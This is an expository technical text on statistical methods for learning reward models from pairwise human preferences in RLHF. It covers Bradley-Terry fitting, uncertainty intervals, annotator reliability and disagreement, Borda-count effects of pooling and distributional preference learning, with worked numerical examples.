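The linear model has a problem similar to that of the unbeaten response. If some η ranks every training pair correctly, doubling it makes every label more probable, so the coefficients grow without limit during fitting. This happens easily when there are many features, and Liu and colleagues report that the internal representation used as φ has 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. A result Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear model with 4,096 features can usually fit up to about 8,000 comparisons perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training data is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anyone's preferences.

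### A language model with a scalar output

Most reward models in RLHF learn the features as well. The output layer that produces the score, called a scalar head, usually works from the network's representation of the last token, and the same network scores both responses. For a comparison with preferred response w and rejected response l, the gradient with respect to all the network's parameters, written θ, is

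(1 − p) · [ ∇_θ r(x, w) − ∇_θ r(x, l) ]

Here p is the predicted probability of the label. Labels that the model already predicts with confidence barely change the model. Each training step moves the parameters along the average gradient over a small batch of comparisons. Because the features now change during training, the likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters, and training is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

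A network this large can also fit nearly all the labels in its training data. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that smoothness keeps the estimated reward differences finite in practice, since a neural network tends to give similar responses similar rewards. Stopping training early also helps, but the best time to stop depends on the test used. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset fell from 74.2 per cent after two passes over the data to 70.9 per cent after three. On a separate benchmark, the third pass raised the score from 51.1 to 52.6.

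### A convergence result and its limits

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained with the BTL loss converges to the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume that a fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers. They also assume that few comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, that the network has a suitable size, and that training comes close to the best fit.

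They measure error by the average log ratio of the true preference probability to the predicted one, capped so that a few overconfident mistakes cannot make it infinite. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for the network's depth, the error shrinks at least as fast as

n^( −(1 + a)s / ((1 + a)s + d) )

where s measures the smoothness of the reward and a, between 0 and 1, measures how rare the lopsided comparisons are. The corresponding bound on the error in reward differences contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows quickly as p approaches 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards. The A/B/C example shows the same effect, since ten wins out of ten leave the size of the difference open.

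The rate depends heavily on d. With s = 2 and a = 1, the exponent is −4/(4 + d). If d is 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. If d is 4,096, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many. Real reward models learn from thousands of comparisons, so the true reward presumably depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has, or has some other structure that the theorem does not use. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but developers cannot use it to estimate how many labels they need.

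### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues then question whether a reward model needs BTL. One common use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same response as the true reward itself. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does, and argue that order consistency is enough for optimisation.

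To connect this idea to noisy labels, they assume only that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in reward is larger. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels also agrees with the true order. With one choice of their constants, the model must match 99.5 per cent of labels to guarantee that it orders even 70 per cent of pairs correctly. No model can match fresh labels more often than the annotators choose the better response, so the labels would have to be almost free of error.

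Their alternative to BTL ignores which responses were compared with each other. It labels each response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart, and uses the log odds of winning as the reward. In the example, A, B and C win 75, 50 and 25 per cent of their comparisons, which gives log odds of 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The order is the same as under BTL, but the gaps are wider. The method works here because every response faced the same mix of opponents. The classifier would give a low reward to a good response that had met only better ones, whereas BTL accounts for the strength of the opponents.

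Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. About 42,000 training prompts came from each of two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models were used in place of the true reward and to simulate annotators. A simulated annotator chose the better response with probability σ(κΔ), where Δ is the difference in true reward and κ is the annotator's reliability. As κ rose from 0.5 to 10, the error rate fell from 38 to 5 per cent. In other runs, the researchers varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000.

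For each setting, the researchers trained a small neural network with the BTL loss, the same network as a classifier, and a decision-tree classifier, all on fixed embeddings from one language model. They tested each by best-of-500 sampling, scored with the simulated true reward. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as labelling errors increased, but BTL did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree far more often than that, so the result favours classifiers, but only for small networks on fixed embeddings. The researchers didn't test the usual practice of fine-tuning a whole language model as the reward model.

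They also compared responses to different prompts. Such comparisons connect parts of the graph that would otherwise stay separate, and could in principle determine the shift c(x), which comparisons within a single prompt cannot. They also tend to involve larger differences in reward, which makes the labels more accurate. In the experiments, these comparisons improved the reward models substantially, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. But a simulated annotator scores every response on one scale, while a person may have no stable opinion about whether a poem is better than an answer about bread.

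Knowing the order of the rewards is also not enough to optimise the KL-penalised objective, because the optimal policy depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and β = 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the optimal policy chooses them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, in the same order, it chooses them 49, 44 and 7 per cent of the time. A reward model for two-stage RLHF therefore has to learn how much better one response is than another, even though a single label records only which one was preferred.

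### Learning from the strength of a preference

Collecting repeated labels for the same comparison shows how strong a preference is, since a response that wins nine times in ten is preferred more strongly than one that wins six times in ten. But repeating every comparison is expensive. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, instead uses indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

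Some annotators are slower than others, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as the labels of one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and fits a Plackett-Luce model to that ranking. Each item in the ranking is a whole comparison with score d = r(x, w) − r(x, l), the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The method adds an item with a score of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which penalises negative differences. If a group has only one comparison, the probability of the ranking is exp(d)/(exp(d) + 1) = σ(d), which is the ordinary BTL model.

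Suppose a group contains one strong preference and one weak one. A model that assigns them reward differences of 2 and 0.5 gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.46, while a model that assigns 1.25 to both gives it 0.34. The ordinary BTL likelihood ignores preference strength, so it is higher for the equal differences (0.60) than for the unequal ones (0.55).

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known rewards and simulated response times. With 50 training comparisons and noisy choices, BTL predicted 76.9 per cent of held-out choices correctly and ResponseRank predicted 80.8 per cent. When response times came from a noisier psychological model of decision-making, ResponseRank's advantage shrank to 1.4 points. Without grouping, when all the response times were in a single ranking, its accuracy with noisy choices dropped to 71.0 per cent, well below BTL's.

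They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons with four human annotations each. The scores below are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| BTL, no strength signal | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank, random strengths | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
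| ResponseRank, agreement among annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random numbers, perhaps because the recorded times also included writing justifications and rating other qualities. The gain from stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance. Using agreement clearly helped, matching BTL's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair, while the BTL model was trained on only one. The experiment therefore shows that information about strength is useful, but not that ResponseRank uses four annotations more efficiently than BTL trained on all of them.

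### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The usual test of a reward model is how often it scores the annotators' preferred response higher in comparisons it has not seen. Even a perfect reward model would score below 100 per cent, because annotators sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward. In the A/B/C example, always choosing the response with the higher reward matches 22 of the 30 labels, or 73 per cent, and no other ranking of the three does better. A model could predict the other eight labels only by memorising them.

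Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on new labels. Suppose a share q of annotators would choose the more popular response in a pair. A model that always picks this response matches a new label with probability q, and two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, q would be 0.84, so the ceiling would be 84 per cent. If instead annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6 per cent. Any other mixture gives a value in between.

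The ceiling also depends on which responses developers compare. Sun and colleagues calculate that 67.5 to 84.3 per cent of labels are correct when rewards follow a normal distribution. The ends of this range correspond to standard deviations of 1 and 3.2 for κ times the difference in reward between two responses. (The paper attributes the figures to the variance of a single response's reward, but they fit the variance of the difference.) Two reward models tested on different datasets can therefore differ in accuracy simply because one dataset contains pairs with more similar rewards.

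Averaging several annotations raises the highest accuracy that a reward model can reach on the test labels. The accuracies of 70.9 and 74.2 per cent for the BTL models are measured against MultiPref test labels, which are majority votes with ties removed. ResponseRank, using annotator agreement, reached 75.4 per cent with half of the training data. Label noise may still account for some of the remaining errors, because four annotations often leave a narrow majority.

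RewardBench 2 mostly asks the reward model to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25 and scores can't be compared with accuracy on pairs. On the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, the same BTL model scored 78.4 and ResponseRank with agreement scored 80.0. All these models were trained on fewer than 8,000 comparisons, and more training data would probably raise their scores. The BTL model's RewardBench 2 score rose from 33.2 with a tenth of the training data to 46.2 with half and 52.6 with all of it.

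## How certain a fitted reward is

In the bread example, with ten labels per pair, A's fitted reward is 1.51 higher than C's and 0.76 higher than B's. Thirty new labels from the same annotators would give somewhat different numbers. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such dataset to the next. Under the BTL model, it depends on how much information each label carries.

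### The information in one comparison

Write d for the true difference in reward between two responses, and p = σ(d) for the probability that the first one wins. The gradient from a single label is the observed preference minus p. It averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

I(d) = p(1 − p)

The information also measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, so more information means a sharper peak. A label on two equally good responses has an information of 0.25. This falls to 0.10 when the rewards differ by 2, and to 0.018 when they differ by 4, because nearly every annotator then gives the same answer. About 14 labels at a difference of 4 provide as much information as one label on two equally good responses.

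Information from independent comparisons adds up. In a linear reward model, let δᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i. The Fisher information is then a matrix:

I(η) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ

With enough data, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal around the true η, with variance matrix I(η)⁻¹. The estimated difference in reward between two responses whose features differ by δ has standard error √(δᵀ I(η)⁻¹ δ). In practice, statisticians evaluate I at the fitted η.

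This result requires that the BTL model is correct, the labels are independent, and the number of coefficients stays fixed as the data grow. The comparisons must also add information in every direction. When each item has a separate reward, this means that the comparison graph is connected. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), Dykstra proved the classical version in 1960, for a fixed set of items as the number of comparisons between every pair grows.

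### Intervals for A, B and C

Ten comparisons of A and B carry an information of 10 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 2.17, and so do ten comparisons of B and C. For A and C the figure is 1.48. With B's reward fixed at zero, the information matrix for A and C has 2.17 + 1.48 = 3.65 on the diagonal and −1.48 off it. Its inverse gives each reward a variance of 0.327 and the pair a covariance of 0.133. The variance of the difference between A and C is therefore

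0.327 + 0.327 − 2 × 0.133 = 0.39

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.62, and the 95 per cent interval is 1.51 ± 1.96 × 0.62, or about 0.3 to 2.7. Annotators might therefore prefer A to C from 57 to 94 per cent of the time.

The normal formula is meant for large samples, and thirty labels are few, so its interval is worth checking against another. The alternative interval contains every value of the difference for which the best achievable log-likelihood is less than 1.92 below its overall maximum. It runs from 0.4 to 2.9, which is slightly higher than the normal interval but similar. The normal formula fails for a response that has never lost a comparison, because its estimated reward is infinite.

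The difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.57 and an interval from −0.4 to 1.9. Since the interval includes zero, we can't tell from these data which answer is better. If the estimates stayed the same, the interval would just exclude zero with 22 comparisons per pair. But new data would change the estimates, and a developer would need about 45 comparisons per pair, or 135 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.76. Comparing only A with B would take about 63 comparisons.

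### The comparison graph as an electrical network

Comparisons with B helped to determine the difference in reward between A and C. We can calculate how much by treating each response as a terminal in an electrical network and each compared pair as a wire whose resistance is one divided by the information from that pair. The large-sample variance of the estimated difference in reward between two responses equals the network's resistance between their terminals.

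The direct wire from A to C has a resistance of 0.68. The route through B has two wires of 0.46 in series, for a total of 0.92. In parallel, the two routes have a resistance of 0.39, which matches the matrix calculation. Without the route through B, the standard error would have been 0.82.

The layout of the graph can matter as much as the number of labels. Suppose ten equally good responses receive 90 labels in total.

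| Layout of the 90 labels | Largest standard error of a difference |
|---|---|
| A chain, ten labels per link | 1.9 |
| One response compared with each of the others ten times | 0.9 |
| All 45 pairs compared twice | 0.6 |

In the chain, the two end responses are nine links apart and every link adds its own error.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave this analogy a theoretical basis. They treated each compared pair as a unit resistor and assumed k comparisons per pair, with k large. They proved that the relative error in the estimated strengths grows as √(R/k), where R is the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. Their error bound is for a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the observed odds, not for maximum likelihood. Earlier bounds used the spectral gap, a single number for how well connected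 a graph is. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) notes that such bounds do not give the correct error rates. For two dense clusters joined by a chain, the older bound grows as n³·⁵ with the number of items n, while the resistance bound grows only as √n.

### Many items, and intervals for ranks

The classical theory assumes a fixed list of items, but in a large tournament each new player adds a parameter. Maximum likelihood can fail when the number of parameters grows with the data, and Neyman and Scott had described a problem in which it never converges to the right answer. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that the Bradley-Terry model avoids this failure when every player meets every other. It does so because each new player also gives all the existing ones another opponent, so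 the information about each of them keeps growing.

Real comparison data are much sparser. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved normality for randomly chosen pairs when each item meets only slightly more than (log n)^1.5 others, even once each. For 1,000 items that expression is about 18, while the previous best result called for something like 500 opponents each (both figures ignore constants). The estimation error for item i is approximately

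(observed wins − expected wins) / Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

so its standard error is roughly what it would be if the opponents' rewards were already known. In simulations the normal approximation was accurate from 500 items upwards. Each item there met about 240 others, however, so the evidence for very sparse data is mainly the proof.

An item's rank is harder to bound than its reward because the rank depends on every other item. To bound the rank of one item among n, Gao and colleagues construct an ordinary 95 per cent interval for that item's reward and wider intervals for the others, extending about √(2 log n) standard errors on each side. If n₁ of the wider intervals lie entirely above the item's own interval and n₂ lie entirely below it, the item's rank is between n₁ + 1 and n − n₂. Fang and colleagues say that a bootstrap method, which repeatedly perturbs the data with random weights, is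 an effective alternative.

Public leaderboards of language models are a natural application. In the Chatbot Arena data mentioned earlier, each of 130 models took part in about 26,000 votes. If a model were evenly matched with its opponents, its score would have a standard error of 0.012. This gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±4 points on the chess scale that leaderboards often use, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. If the 130 models were spread evenly over 400 points, neighbours would be about 3 points apart. The method of Gao and colleagues could not then separate a mid-table model from the three on either side, so the model's rank interval would cover seven places.

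These intervals account only for sampling error. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that arena comparisons are highly unbalanced, that the better model may depend on the prompt, and that judges may be biased. More votes would narrow the interval around a biased score without correcting the bias.

### Why a reward model is harder

Unlike a leaderboard, which needs only one number per model, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has seen yet, so its uncertainty depends on which features differ between the responses being compared. Suppose every training comparison is between a correct explanation, with features (1, 0), and practical advice, with features (0, 1). The labels then give information only about η₁ − η₂. If a new response has both features, (1, 1), its reward differs from that of the correct explanation by η₂. The training comparisons can't determine η₂ on its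 own, so the standard error of this difference is infinite however many labels the developer has collected.

Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, which makes the assumption of a fixed number of coefficients doubtful. When a logistic regression has one coefficient for every few labels, its fitted coefficients tend to be too large and the usual standard errors too small.

Reported standard errors can also be too small because labels that share a prompt or an annotator can have correlated errors. If the errors in the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses have an average correlation of 0.1, the variance of an estimate can be 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 4.5 times what the formula for independent labels gives, which makes the true standard error about twice the reported one. Statisticians can correct for this by resampling whole prompts or whole annotators instead of single labels. The correction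 works well only when there are many prompts or annotators to resample, and it is awkward when the same annotators label the same prompts.

### Contextual rewards with unequal annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for a reward that depends on both prompt and response, when some annotators are more reliable than others. Their model multiplies the difference in reward by a reliability κ(u), which depends on recorded characteristics u of the annotator, such as age or familiarity with language models:

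P(A preferred to B | x, u) = σ( κ(u) · η·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)] ), where κ(u) = ψ₀(u) + γ·ψ(u)

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and γ has to be estimated. Doubling κ and halving η would leave every probability the same, so the model fixes the coefficient of ψ₀ at one.

The log-likelihood is concave in η when γ is fixed and in γ when η is fixed, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between gradient steps for the two. Liu and colleagues prove that its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after enough steps, and that the estimates become normal. The information left for the reward coefficients is

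I_ηη − I_ηγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γη

where each block is a part of the joint information matrix. The subtracted term is the information lost because reliability is unknown, and it makes the intervals for rewards wider.

The proofs assume a linear reward on a fixed number of known features, independent comparisons, a starting point close to the truth, and only weak interaction between the estimates of η and γ. They also assume that the features vary enough between paired responses to determine every coefficient. An interval for a single response's reward makes sense only under this last assumption, which rules out features that depend only on the prompt and whose effect on reward cannot be estimated from comparisons.

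The intervals had close to their nominal coverage in simulations that met the modelling assumptions, with three reward features and two reliability coefficients. With 600 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals for the rewards of four test responses contained the true value 94.9 to 95.3 per cent of the time. With 200 comparisons, they contained it 91.7 to 94.3 per cent of the time, so they were a little too narrow.

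The researchers then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from many language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 pairwise comparisons and used 80 per cent of them for training. They took 2,048 features from a small language model, which leaves about 17 training labels per coefficient, far fewer than in the simulations. The labels are also not independent, because each person contributed about 28 pairs on average and some of these pairs share a scored answer. Both problems cast doubt on some very narrow intervals for reliability. For people somewhat familiar with language models, for instance, the estimated coefficient is 0.203, with an interval from 0.196 to 0.210.

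The intervals for differences in reward were wide. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for their difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. A cocktail recipe scored 1.445 and an answer that trailed off into unrelated messages scored −0.101, with an interval for the difference from 0.38 to 2.71. The researchers also compared two language models on 805 prompts, counting a tie whenever the interval included zero, and the first model had only six more wins than losses.

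Part of this width may come from how the intervals were calculated. The researchers add the variances of the two estimated rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they come from different models. But both rewards use the same estimated coefficients, so their errors are correlated. In the bread example, adding the variances would give the difference between A and C a standard error of 0.81 instead of 0.62. Two answers to one prompt usually have similar features, so the correct formula, √(δᵀ I(η)⁻¹ δ), would usually give narrower intervals and fewer ties.

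### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for the rewards and update it with the labels. The exact posterior has no simple formula under the BTL model. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred at its peak, whose variance is the inverse of the curvature there. If the rewards of A, B and C have independent standard normal priors, the estimated difference between A and C shrinks from 1.51 to 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.55.

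For a network with 8 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have more than 10¹⁹ entries. A cheaper version treats everything below the scalar head as fixed and applies the approximation only to the last layer. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 17 million entries:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ + λI

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance). For a new pair with feature difference δ, the variance of the difference in reward is δᵀH⁻¹δ. Averaging the BTL probability over this uncertainty moves it towards one half. For example, if the estimated difference and its standard deviation are both 2, the predicted probability falls from 88 to about 78 per cent.

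Such probabilities are calibrated if events given 78 per cent happen 78 per cent of the time. This depends on the features and the prior, both of which the formula takes as given. If the network maps an unusual response to a feature vector similar to those in the training data, the interval will be narrow even though the score may be badly wrong. A network that has fitted its training labels with 99 per cent confidence leaves an information of only 0.01 per label, so in many directions the prior, through λ, largely determines the interval's width.

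With a very weak prior, the last-layer method reduces to the normal approximation for maximum likelihood. The simulations by Liu and colleagues are therefore indirect evidence that the method can work with a few known features and a correct model, but they do not test learned features. Nobody knows the true rewards behind real comparisons, so developers can check the predicted probabilities against new labels but not the intervals for the rewards.

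### When earlier answers decide the next question

Developers often use existing labels to decide which comparison to collect next. As long as the choice depends only on earlier data, the likelihood stays the same, so the fitted rewards come from the same formula. But choosing comparisons this way changes how the estimates vary from one dataset to another, which is the variation a standard error describes.

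Suppose a developer drops a response if it loses its first two comparisons and otherwise requests two more. A response that truly wins half the time is dropped with probability 1/4, with a recorded win rate of 0 per cent. In the remaining cases its recorded win rate averages 58 per cent. The overall average is 44 per cent, because a dropped response gets no further comparisons that could raise its rate.

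Stopping rules cause a similar problem. If a developer computes a 95 per cent interval after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as one excludes zero, two equally good responses will appear to differ about 19 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

Some intervals allow for continuous checking, but they are wider. A developer can also choose a random share of the queries without looking at earlier answers and compute intervals from those alone, though this wastes some labels. A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, but its 95 per cent intervals need not contain the truth 95 per cent of the time in repeated use. RLHF data can combine adaptive queries with unequal annotators and shifting prompts, and the survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference under all these conditions as largely an open problem.

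## Annotators who err or disagree

The BTL model gives all annotators the same reward, so it attributes every disagreement between them to chance. An example from the PRISM dataset, used in Liu and colleagues' survey, fits this account. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before, and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa. Anyone who preferred the first answer probably made a mistake.

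Other split votes come from people who want different things. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is a star?" A reader who knows some science may want to hear about luminous plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old will get more from "a giant glowing ball in the sky". More labels average out mistakes, but when annotators disagree, the estimate settles on a mixture of their preferences that may not describe any of them.

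### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the 40 or so contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. They report 77.3 per cent agreement among contractors who had produced no training data, and cite 73 per cent for researchers comparing summaries in earlier work. Agreement was lower in Anthropic's dialogue data, where Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed about 63 per cent of the time.

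These rates do not separate error from disagreement, but asking the same annotators to label the same comparisons again would help. If their labels differ only because of error, annotators will repeat their own labels about as often as they agree with one another, whereas annotators who firmly disagree will always repeat their own. The second round has to come late enough that they have forgotten their first answers.

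### Annotators of unequal reliability

The usual model of error is the reliability model from the earlier sections, with a separate κⱼ for each annotator j:

P(A preferred to B | x, j) = σ( κⱼ · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] )

An annotator with κ = 0 picks at random. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, an annotator with κ = 0.5 picks the better response 62 per cent of the time, and one with κ = 3 picks it 95 per cent of the time.

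One annotator's labels identify only the product of the annotator's reliability, κ, and the reward difference. If an annotator picks A over B 77 per cent of the time, the product is 1.2, which could mean a reliability of 1 and a difference of 1.2, or a reliability of 3 and a difference of 0.4. More labels from the same annotator would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

Overlap between annotators adds the missing information. Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same two pairs many times.

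| Annotator | A over B | Log odds | B over C | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62% | 0.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 73% | 1.0 | 88% | 2.0 |

Ben's log odds are twice Ana's on both pairs, so he is twice as reliable. Both annotators' log odds imply that the reward gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The overall scale is still arbitrary, but we can set it by choosing κ = 1 for Ana. If Ana had labelled only A against B and Ben only B against C, Ben's higher log odds could have come from greater reliability or a larger reward gap.

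Overlap also lets us test whether annotators share a reward. If Ben had preferred B to C only 62 per cent of the time, no pair of reliabilities would have fitted the table, and he and Ana would probably want different things. Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same pair. Any overlap has to come from features that their comparisons share, and its usefulness depends on how good those features are.

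A single κ per person is a crude summary because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the same annotator may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. A more serious problem is that people with unusual preferences can look careless. Suppose the shared reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and one annotator cares only about whether it gives practical advice. If the two features are unrelated in the data, that annotator's labels are unrelated to correctness, so the fitted κ is close to zero and the model treats a consistent preference as random labeling.

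This complicates the 2025 analysis of PRISM by Liu, Lu and Sun, described in the previous section. The positive reliability coefficient for people somewhat familiar with language models may mean that they made fewer mistakes or that their tastes were closer to the shared reward.

### What pooling does to strong preferences

Suppose half of the annotators have a reward difference of 4 in favour of A over B, and the other half are indifferent. The first group picks A 98 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, so A wins 74 per cent of the pooled comparisons. The BTL model converts this rate into a reward difference of 1.05, although the average difference across annotators is 2.

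The estimate is too low because the logistic curve flattens. If the strong preference grew from 4 to 10, the average would rise to 5, but the pooled rate would reach only 75 per cent and the fitted difference would reach only 1.10.

The same 74 per cent could come from error. Perhaps everybody would prefer A on reflection, but half of the annotators are careful and the rest click at random. Random clicks are not opinions, so the difference to estimate is then 4, on the careful annotators' scale. If the other half are truly indifferent, their indifference should count, and 2 is a reasonable summary. The BTL estimate is wrong in both cases, and we can't tell from anonymous labels on this pair which case applies.

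### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a BTL model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda counts. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the rate at which people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The labels may depend on what the paper calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions.

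The proof assumes unlimited labels on uniformly random pairs and a reward function that can give each response any value. The result holds because the best fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. When all pairs are equally common, a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more observed wins. The paper adds a small penalty on large rewards to keep the estimates finite, which doesn't change the order. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly, because some responses are compared with stronger alternatives than others, and a neural network can't set the rewards of similar responses independently.

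In the following example, each annotator always picks the response with the higher personal reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the other 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average reward | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted BTL reward | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A has the highest average reward, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest fitted reward, because everybody prefers it to C. A policy optimised against these scores would favour B.

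In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's reward for a response with the share of responses that the person likes less, and then averages over people. Extreme preferences therefore lose most of their extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their pooled labels learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few users who need them. But they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

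The Borda count also rewards strategic labelling. If the 60 per cent in the table falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

Pooling does preserve the order of the average rewards when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Outside such cases, no method can always recover that order from pooled comparisons, however many there are, because different orders can produce the same labels. In the table, lowering the majority's reward for A from 10 to 1.1 would reduce A's average to 0.66, below B's, without changing any label.

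### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's dialogue data. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons together, the training data doesn't show which instruction applied to each. The researchers then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one that gave the harmful help.

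| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness avoided nearly all the harmful responses but did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The combined model still picked the harmful response a quarter of the time, because a response that complies is often more helpful.

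Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. One version uses a neural network to fit Thurstone's general law with independent errors, giving each response its own mean and variance. A high variance suggests that hidden context affects the labels for that response, though ordinary mistakes can also increase the variance. The means explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict without being given the instructions.

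A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile of the predicted range. With a second version, which predicts probabilities on a fixed grid of rewards, ranking by the first percentile cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 per cent. Reward models made these choices, and the researchers did not train a policy against those models. The rule also suits this dataset unusually well because the disagreement was about harm. On other data, it would penalise a harmless joke that only some people find funny.

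### Whose reward to estimate

If people want different things, better labels do not settle what the reward model should estimate. Suppose three answers to "What is a star?" have the following rewards for students and for young children.

| Answer | Students | Children | Average, 80% students | Average, 20% students | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
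| In between | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Simple | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

**An average reward** gives everyone's preferences weight and needs only one model. The answer that maximizes it brings the greatest total benefit of any single answer. In the table, the detailed answer is best for an audience of mostly students, and the simple one for an audience of mostly children. A developer who collects labels from students and deploys the model to children therefore has to reweight the average. Each person's labels also identify only the product of their reward and κ, so a careful labeler looks the same as one with strong preferences. Averaging across people therefore requires an assumption about their reliability that cannot be checked from the comparisons.

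**One reward per group** avoids blending students with children and lets a developer see where the groups differ. It also makes the estimates less precise, since splitting the labels among ten equal groups makes each group's standard errors about three times as large. PRISM's 42,306 comparisons, split equally among its countries, would give about 560 per country, far too few to fit thousands of coefficients. Somebody also has to define the groups in advance, and people within a group still disagree.

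**A personal reward** lets the model give the detailed answer to the student and the simple one to the child. Fitting a separate model for each person is hopeless with PRISM's average of 28 comparisons per participant. Lee and colleagues instead share information across people through their recorded characteristics u:

r(u, x, y) = uᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

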